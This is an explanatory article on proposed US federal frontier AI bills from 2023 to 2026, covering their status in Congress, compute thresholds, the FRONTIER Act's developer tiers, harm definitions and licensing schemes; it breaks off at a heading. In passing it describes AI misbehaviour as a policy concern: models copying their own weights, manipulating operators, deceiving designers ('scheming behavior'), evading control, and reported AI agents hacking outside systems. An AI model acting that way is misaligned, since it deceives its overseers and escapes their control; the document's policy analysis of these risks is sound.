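# Safeguards in proposed US federal frontier AI bills, 2023 to 2026

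## The proposals and where each stood in Congress

Frontier AI bills in the US Congress would place legal duties on companies developing the most capable AI models. Between September 2023 and November 2026, senators and representatives from both parties put forward at least ten such proposals, some as short outlines and others as full bills. Several would have required companies to obtain a government licence or submit to federal testing before releasing a model. Others relied mainly on published safety plans and outside audits, and one would have banned the most advanced systems. None had become law by 6 December 2026.

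A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability, which in 2026 meant the strongest models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Lawmakers needed a way to identify such models in a statute, and most of them used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip running at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Compute is only a stand-in for capability, but a company can estimate it before training starts.

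In these proposals, a safeguard is a duty the law would place on a developer or a government agency to protect against the dangers of a frontier model. Engineers also use the word for the filters that make a chatbot refuse to explain how to produce a nerve agent. Under a bill, a developer might have to test its model for that danger and report the result, or a federal agency might have to run the test. Most of the proposals aim to prevent harm on a very large scale, which could occur if a model helped a terrorist build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

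### From outline to law

Only an introduced bill can become law. A member of Congress introduces a bill by filing its full text in the House or the Senate, where it receives a number (H.R. in the House, S. in the Senate) and goes to a committee. A discussion draft also contains full legal text, but its sponsors have released it for comment without filing it. A legislative framework is a published outline of what a law should contain, without bill text.

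A framework can leave open hard questions that must be settled in a bill, such as who would oversee frontier models. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an archived copy of an outline by Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues, lists four candidates for that role: a new interagency group, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

A newly introduced bill goes first to a committee with authority over its subject, and most bills go no further. If the committee's chair schedules a markup, members debate the text, amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Party leaders may still never call a floor vote on a bill the committee approves. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The House passes bills by simple majority, but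 the Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to pass most legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Neither party held that many seats in these years, so a Senate bill usually needed support from both. The two chambers must pass the same text, and the president must then sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when it ends, and their sponsors must reintroduce them and start over. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027.

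### The proposals in date order

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Form | Core idea | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Sens. Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Framework | An independent body licenses developers of sophisticated models | Publication |
| April 2024 | Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks | Sens. Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I) | Framework, sent as a letter | A licence before release, based on four extreme risks | Request for comments by 17 May 2024 |
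| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | The same four and Sen. Hassan (D) | Senate bill | A review office in the Commerce Department | Lapsed 3 January 2025 |
| 29 September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Senate bill | An Energy Department program evaluates advanced AI | Referral to Senate Commerce Committee, 29 September 2025 |
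| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft | National AI rules that displace some state laws for three years | Release for comment; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | House bill | Transparency, audits and incident reports, with duties tiered by developer size | Referral to two House committees, 23 July 2026 |
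| September 2026 | Untitled Senate proposal | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Outline under negotiation | A duty to design against catastrophic risk, and a federal power to block releases | Talks at a standstill, 29 September 2026 |
| 23 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I), Rep. Casar (D) | Bill, unnumbered when unveiled | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Unveiling, 23 September 2026 |
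| 19 November 2026 | Revisions to the FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan (D) | Proposed changes to a pending bill | Changes to the July text | Release, 19 November 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Outline, with bill text to follow | Federal safety requirements that states may exceed | Release, 19 November 2026 |

Senators Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Josh Hawley of Missouri published their framework less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. In the text, which is preserved in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), they proposed licensing developers of facial recognition as well as developers of models like GPT-4. They also covered deepfakes, export controls and children's use of AI. Almost every sentence is about what Congress or companies "should" do. The framework centres on an independent oversight body but does not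 specify its name, budget or place in the government.

Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a much narrower proposal, this time as a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page for the bill still listed that referral as the latest step and recorded no floor debate. In September 2026, according to Solender, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote and cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into outside systems.

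The Romney framework of April 2024 was narrower, covering only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from future models. Romney, a Utah Republican, wrote it with Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine. AGORA, the database that holds the text, wrongly lists the framework as "enacted" on the day it appeared. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, describes it as a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, gives an email address for comments and quotes Romney's hope that it would be a "starting point for discussion". Neither chamber voted on it.

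The four senators turned the outline into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, and introduced it with Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire in December 2024. The bill placed the oversight office in the Commerce Department, settling a question they had left open in April. It had almost no chance of passing because the 118th Congress had only weeks left. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, the same day Romney retired from the Senate.

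The most developed of the bipartisan proposals is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft in early June 2026. Its contested part is preemption, under which federal law would displace state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The same article reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

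On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft's release, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier model provisions as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined them as sponsors. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, Peters said he had backed the June draft to get a better bill, and credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with the improvement. Subramanyam called the result "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass in the current Congress.

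In July, the House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he also wanted to add language on keeping models contained. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking record from September, shows no action after the July referral. It lists the bill at "25% progression", which reflects only its introduction.

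Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. For a sponsor's changes to become part of a bill, a committee or the full House has to adopt them, or the sponsor has to introduce a new bill that includes them.

On the same day, two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, joined Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in outlining a rival bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their plan combines safety frameworks and incident reporting with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It was at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the committees that would handle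 it.

The Senate's own effort in 2026 had more powerful backers but much less written text. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the main terms for Reuters on 11 September. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, the government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge such a decision in court. Her sources were mostly unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. All the terms were still under negotiation, so they are best read as the senators' bargaining positions that month.

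Three days later there was still no published text, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cruz had already cancelled a markup planned for the weeks before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

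Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders's office announced a "forthcoming" bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two men unveiled it on 23 September. It did not yet have a number then, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence chiefly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Unlike the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, it had no Republican sponsor at its unveiling.

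On 6 December 2026 the 119th Congress had four weeks left. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills still waiting in committee while members planned for the 120th Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January, including S. 2938 and H.R. 9925, will need a sponsor to reintroduce it under a new number. The SAFE AI Act is still only an outline, so it would lose no formal progress if its text first appeared in the new Congress.

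## Which models and developers the bills would cover

Most of the proposals use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute to determine which companies they would bind. The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's copy of the Romney framework cites the order as the source of the figure, and the later bills kept it. California, New York and Illinois also use it, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the Great American AI Act draft with those states' laws. The proposals differ on which kinds of model count, whether the developer's size matters and who could change the definition later.

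| Proposal | Models covered | Size of company | Changing the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | "Sophisticated general-purpose" models, and models in high-risk uses | No test | No procedure |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Above 10^26, and either general-purpose or meant for certain sensitive fields | No test | Regular re-evaluation, with no procedure |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | As in the Romney framework, if people in the US can use the model | No test | Commerce Secretary sends Congress any recommended changes every two years |
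| S. 2938, September 2025 | Any AI system above 10^26 | No test | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress must approve |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | General-purpose models above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million, with a higher tier above $500 million | Yearly recommendations to Congress from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | General-purpose models above 10^26 | No test for the lowest tier; revenue and spending tests for two higher tiers | Commerce Department may raise the thresholds |

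### What 10^26 operations means in practice

Engineers usually estimate training compute from two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training data. They multiply the two together and then multiply by six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six reflects the work of training on a single token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

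6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

which is just over the line. With 16 trillion tokens the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the same model would fall outside most of the bills.

This calculation assumes that every parameter is used for every token. In a "mixture of experts" design, only part of the network handles each token and only that part counts, so a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to whether a bill applies. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would need about 5.1 × 10^24 operations for the same 17 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the threshold.

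S. 2938 would cover any AI system above its compute threshold, including a very large weather model. The FRONTIER Act would exclude the weather model because it covers only general-purpose models, which it calls foundation models. The Romney framework would have covered general-purpose models and also specialised models for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It would have covered the specialised models only above 10^26 operations, so a small model built to design viruses would have been exempt, however dangerous it was.

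The four senators' later bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, kept that structure and also covered companies that do not train models. It placed duties on sellers of advanced chips, cloud providers and any data centre able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a data centre would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework set no compute threshold. The text published by Blumenthal's office refers to "sophisticated general-purpose" models and to models in "high-risk situations", whatever their size. A company could not tell from this wording whether its model was sophisticated enough to count. But the wording did cover GPT-4, which was already on the market, while a 10^26 threshold would not have. In April 2024, Senator Jack Reed's office described the models covered by the Romney framework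 as "still yet to be developed", which implies that GPT-4, then a year old, fell below that framework's threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, S. 2938, adopted the 10^26 threshold and dropped the high-risk uses.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act defines a "frontier developer" as any entity that has trained or started to train a frontier model, even if it has no income. To enter either of two higher tiers, a company must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A "large frontier developer" has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large frontier developer", the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Every frontier developer must report on its models. Large ones must also publish safety frameworks and hire auditors, and very large ones must do all of this and submit to licensed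 verification organizations.

Both amounts are totals over the preceding 36 months and include the company's affiliates. The company recalculates them on the first day of each month, so it can move up a tier mid-year. Revenue from any source counts, whether or not it comes from AI. Spending covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

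The four invented developers below have each trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Invented developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| University spin-off | $20 million | $400 million | Frontier developer |
| Business software company | $8 billion | $9 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Consumer technology group | $90 billion | $30 billion | Very large frontier developer |
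| Research lab with no product | None | $14 billion | Frontier developer |

The software company has more than enough revenue for the top tier, but its spending is $1 billion too low. The research lab has spent more than the software company and may have built a stronger model, yet it is in the lowest tier with the spin-off.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, urged the House to pass the bill but called this a loophole. He proposed that a company should count as very large if it passes either test, which would cover both the research lab and the software company. King discussed only the top tier, but a lab without revenue would also fall outside the "large" tier and so would not need a safety framework. A well-funded lab that keeps its models for internal research could remain exempt for years.

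A smaller flaw is that the bill's definition of an affiliate, read literally, leaves out a parent company that owns a developer directly. The definition refers to an entity that controls another "through an intermediary" or stands in a similar indirect relationship. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended to exclude direct owners, and adding a few words would fix the definition.

Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, used a simpler test based only on gross revenue in the previous calendar year, again including that of affiliates. A company needed more than $50 million to count as a frontier developer and more than $500 million to count as a large one. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the state laws have no revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers. The draft would not have covered either the research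 lab or the spin-off, so the July bill is stricter for developers with low revenue.

The FRONTIER Act is more lenient than the draft at the top. Under the draft, every company with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have needed a licensed verification organization. The FRONTIER Act keeps that requirement only for very large developers. For the middle tier, the Act's revenue threshold is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, which is a thirtieth of the draft's figure. Because that threshold is so low, the $1 billion spending threshold is mostly what separates large developers from small ones.

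### Models built on another company's model

The definitions are harder to apply when a company starts from somebody else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The start-up then uses another 10^22 operations to fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose.

The FRONTIER Act counts the compute for the original training run together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a start-up uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model, and the combined total exceeds the bill's threshold of 10^26, then on one reading the start-up has made a frontier model and owes the same reports as any other frontier developer. On a narrower reading, only the start-up's own operations count, and they are a ten-thousandth of the threshold.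 The bill's definition of a frontier developer favours the narrower reading, since it describes an entity that has itself trained a frontier model using the required amount of compute. Still, the text does not settle the point, which matters a good deal to small companies that build on open-weight models.

Regulations might not settle whose compute goes into the total, either. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. But that term concerns changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature.

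The Senate bills define "developer" more clearly and much more broadly. The December 2024 bill counted anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer. S. 2938 includes anyone who owns a covered model or "substantially modifies" one for commercial use, but it doesn't define "substantially modifies". Neither bill's definition depends on the developer's size, so a two-person firm selling a customised version of a large open-weight model could have the same status as the company that spent billions training the original.

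### The harms each proposal counts

The bills also differ on which dangers a developer or agency would have to look for. Under the Romney framework, the government's evaluation would have considered only four threats (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear), and for each one the senators had in mind a person misusing the model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argued in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that this left out harm from a model's own behaviour. Even without a malicious user, a model might launch a cyberattack to gain resources, copy its own weights to another computer or manipulate the people operating it. This could happen during training or internal use. The framework placed its evaluation just before release, which MIRI considered too late, so it wanted tests to begin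 during training. MIRI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to monitor these risks voluntarily.

MIRI acknowledged that tests for autonomy would be difficult. To test for misuse, experts can choose a dangerous task and see whether a person can do it with the model's help. A test for autonomy has to identify everything the model could do, and researchers had no reliable way to know when they had found all of its abilities. MIRI argued that this difficulty called for more research and did not justify leaving the risk out. The senators did not take this advice. Seven months later, their bill added radiological threats to the list but required safety testing only for weapons and cyber risks.

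S. 2938 uses the broad term "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, possible weaponization by an adversary, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, as well as "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do.

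Some of these definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", even if no harm results. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French would qualify. This breadth matters less because the term determines what the Energy Department gathers data on, not who must comply or who pays a fine. A broad definition is defensible for research, but lawmakers would need a much narrower one if they ever attached penalties to the term.

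In the FRONTIER Act, "catastrophic risk" has a minimum size. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
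- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The last item partly addresses MIRI's objection, but only where the loss of control could lead to harm on that scale. The list does not include job losses or damage to civil liberties.

The definition also excludes information available in substantially similar form outside an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. Property includes intangible property but not the value of shares, so a stock market crash alone would not reach the $1 billion mark.

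The June draft contained only the exclusion for federal activity and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. That change could be important because the bill does not define "incident". If a model working on its own extorted $2 million from each of 600 companies over several months, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a lawyer for the developer would argue that these were 600 separate incidents.

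### The dispute over compute thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training starts. A capability threshold can't be applied that early because, as MIRI observed in 2024, nobody can know what a model will be able to do until after training. Under a law based purely on capability, companies would have to run expensive tests to learn whether the law's testing requirements applied to them. A compute threshold also spares most of the industry any work. King counts among the FRONTIER Act's strengths that it would place no obligations on companies without frontier models, which are the vast majority.

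MIRI accepted compute as a starting point but called the specific numbers "initial heuristics" and worried that they would go out of date. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and MIRI cited a 2024 estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. If that rate had held from May 2024 to December 2026, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would now take about 7 × 10^24. This extrapolates from an old estimate, but even at half that rate, the compute needed would have fallen almost fourfold.

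A developer could also stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The compute used to train the large model does not obviously count towards the small model's total. The FRONTIER Act covers distillation in its emergency orders, which would extend to models trained on the outputs of a restricted model, but not in its definition of a frontier model. Models can also perform better by doing more computation while answering a question, and none of the thresholds measures that.

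Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them by regulation, but may not lower them. Under the same section, the Under Secretary must set each threshold where it will best capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If better algorithms made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, that instruction would call for a lower threshold, but Congress would have to pass another law to set one.

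One argument for letting the threshold rise is that, as chips become cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations with models that are no longer near the leading edge, and a fixed threshold would burden them for little benefit. The sponsors may also have wanted to reassure small developers that an agency could not extend the law to them. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". But allowing only increases relies on the assumption that dangerous models will always need at least as much compute as they do now, which MIRI disputed two years earlier. King wants Congress to allow changes in both directions, "at minimum".

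S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary propose a rule raising or lowering the compute threshold, or replacing it with a definition that did not use compute. The rule would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Because a joint resolution must go through the same process as a bill, the Secretary could in effect only recommend changes. The December 2024 bill and the June 2026 draft were no more flexible, since they provided only for recommendations to Congress.

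The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common alternative, in which Congress writes a general definition into the statute and an agency issues a more detailed one that it can update as the technology changes. None of these bills authorizes an agency to issue and update such a definition.

King would also add a second way for a model to qualify. The Commerce Department would choose a set of demanding benchmarks, and a foundation model that scored high enough on any one of them would count as a frontier model regardless of compute. This would cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But it would lose some of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive, because a developer would learn its status only after training, and somebody would have to decide which smaller models to test. Anthropic, which would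 itself be subject to these laws, has proposed covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and using revenue and spending thresholds to cover very large developers.

The superintelligence ban would define covered systems by capability alone, at least in Sanders and Casar's summary, which gives no compute figure. It would cover AI that performs at human level or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The summary names no test for either ability. S. 2938 defines superintelligence more strictly, requiring human-level performance, long periods of autonomous operation and the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control, but it uses the term only to direct the Energy Department's research.

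## Licences and registration

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs the government's permission before it may build or release a model. To apply for a licence, the developer gives the regulator evidence that the model is safe enough. If the regulator refuses, the developer can fix the problem and apply again, appeal, or give up the release, but going ahead anyway breaks the law. Similarly, American drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under most product safety law, by contrast, a company may sell without asking, and the government acts afterwards if it finds a violation.

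### The Blumenthal-Hawley scheme

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of September 2023 was the first of the proposals to call for licences. Its one paragraph on the subject, reproduced in AGORA, would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses, to register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (rules for collecting and handling data) and reporting adverse incidents.

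The oversight body could audit companies applying for licences. Its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules, to discourage them from being lenient with companies they hoped to work for later. It would also keep a public database of models and incidents, and report on AI's effects on the economy, including jobs.

All of these conditions concern a company's procedures. The framework names no test result that would lead to a refusal, so a company with a thorough testing programme might keep its licence even if the tests showed its latest model was dangerous. The framework also sets no deadline for licensing decisions, provides no appeal, and leaves it unclear whether each new model would need its own licence. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the law firm Covington. The bill he and Hawley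 introduced in 2025 centred on federal testing.

### Where the idea came from

Blumenthal and Hawley led the Senate subcommittee that questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 16 May 2023. The official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that licensing quickly became the main proposal. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to revoke a licence.

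Altman later gave Senator John Kennedy a fuller plan. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and a model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast, Altman answered that he wanted one for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and not for the models of 2023. He thought artificial general intelligence might take a long time to arrive.

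Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, wanted a system closer to the FDA's. A developer would present a "safety case", an argument that the benefits of its model outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. He also wanted an agency that could recall a model after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men. She argued for rules on dangerous uses of AI, enforced by existing agencies, because waiting for a new agency could delay action on existing harms. But she accepted that some tools might "potentially" need a licence, and told Senator Cory Booker she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

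*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examined licensing more carefully. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper presented licensing as the strictest of several options, after voluntary certification and fines, and as justified only for the riskiest AI, where other methods looked inadequate. It warned that requiring licences for the models of the time could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger.

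The paper distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. Drug approval resembles a deployment licence. Development licences are rarer, but the paper gives two examples: American aircraft builders need a special certificate to fly an experimental plane, and laboratories must register with the government before they handle certain dangerous germs and toxins. A deployment licence alone could come too late for AI because thieves might steal a model before its release. A company might also use a powerful model internally for months, or never release it. A development licence could therefore require good security and a risk assessment before training began.

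In January 2024, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, extended the idea of licensing to hardware in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A single licence covering all three stages could achieve much the same, as could a release licence with conditions on how the developer had trained the model.

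### The Romney framework

The Romney framework, published three months after Smith's article, dealt with the same three stages but required a licence only for the last. According to the text in AGORA, companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Developers would notify the overseer when developing a frontier model and before starting a training run. They would also have to build in safeguards against the four threats the framework covers and protect the model from theft and leaks.

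Before releasing a model, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a tiered licence. A low-risk model could receive a licence for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier model might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use. Tiers would allow more flexibility than simple approval or refusal, and would account for the fact that the same model can be much more dangerous with some users than with others.

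The senators explained their reasoning in the letter reproduced in the Office of Sen. Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). They conceded that a determined person, particularly one with expertise, could already find much of the relevant weapons information online, but worried that a model would gather it in one place and explain it to people without training. They also noted that President Biden's executive order already required developers to report on their most advanced models, and they asked Congress to consider a permanent framework. Those reporting duties lapsed with the order in January 2025.

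The framework gave a reason for each of its four candidate regulators:

- An interagency body could draw on specialists from across the government. The model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies.
- The Commerce Department already had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.
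- The Energy Department had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience of guarding nuclear secrets.
- A new agency could take on risks that did not fit any existing agency's job.

Smith had considered much the same list and thought none of the options fit neatly. Whichever body Congress chose would have to hire people who understood machine learning, and most of them worked in industry or universities. Blumenthal had made a similar point at the 2023 hearing, when he told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them".

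Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, responded to the Senate's AI roadmap by calling for the most advanced general-purpose systems to be assessed, audited and licensed before deployment.

### What the 2024 review office could do

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have put its Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under an Under Secretary whom the Senate would have to confirm. The U.S. Senate text sets out the following procedure:

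1. The developer tests its model using the office's evaluation, then sends the office a written notice and the results.
2. The Under Secretary may open a review, and must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice.
3. The office scores the results against a standard rubric and decides whether the developer has done enough to stop the model producing outputs that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.
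4. If the remaining risk to national security is too great, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment. The developer must receive notice within five days of the end of the review, and the office owes it an explanation.
5. The developer may ask for a second review, which the office must complete within another 90 days. It may also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

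Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

This power to veto a release is weaker than a licence, because a developer had to submit its test results but did not need the office's approval. The first review was optional, so if the Under Secretary did nothing, the developer was free to proceed. The bill also did not expressly require the developer to wait for the 90 days to pass, so a company could have released a model the day after sending its notice.

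An early release might not matter much for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, because the company could switch it off after a prohibition. But if the company had published the model's weights, people would already have copies that the government could not get back. The bill allowed the Commerce Secretary to set timelines by regulation, which could probably have included a waiting period, but putting one in the statute would have been safer.

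The bill had a similar gap after release. The Under Secretary could prohibit a model only as the result of a review, and a first review could begin only after the developer gave notice. If the office allowed a model's release and researchers discovered a year later that the model could help design a pathogen, the bill offered no obvious way to withdraw it.

The tiers in the April framework also disappeared. The office could prohibit deployment but had no express power to limit it to vetted customers. A developer could still propose such limits when it asked for a second review.

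The bill was more specific about how developers and their suppliers would have to protect the technology. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would work with the National Security Agency and NIST to choose or write security standards for model weights and other sensitive information. Developers would have to follow those standards and report on how they did so. The bill set no deadline for choosing or writing them, although most of the office's own standards were due within a year.

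Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would have to identify their foreign customers, recording each customer's name, internet address where applicable, where they would use the product, and who ultimately owned the business. They would also have to flag customers or transactions that could threaten national security. Owners of very large data centres would only have to report each site's location and the owner's name.

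Eight named agencies would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointments and pay, which would have helped it compete for engineers. The bill authorised $50 million for the office. That is small compared with the cost of a single frontier training run, but reviewing a developer's test results costs much less than training a model.

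### Registration under the FRONTIER Act

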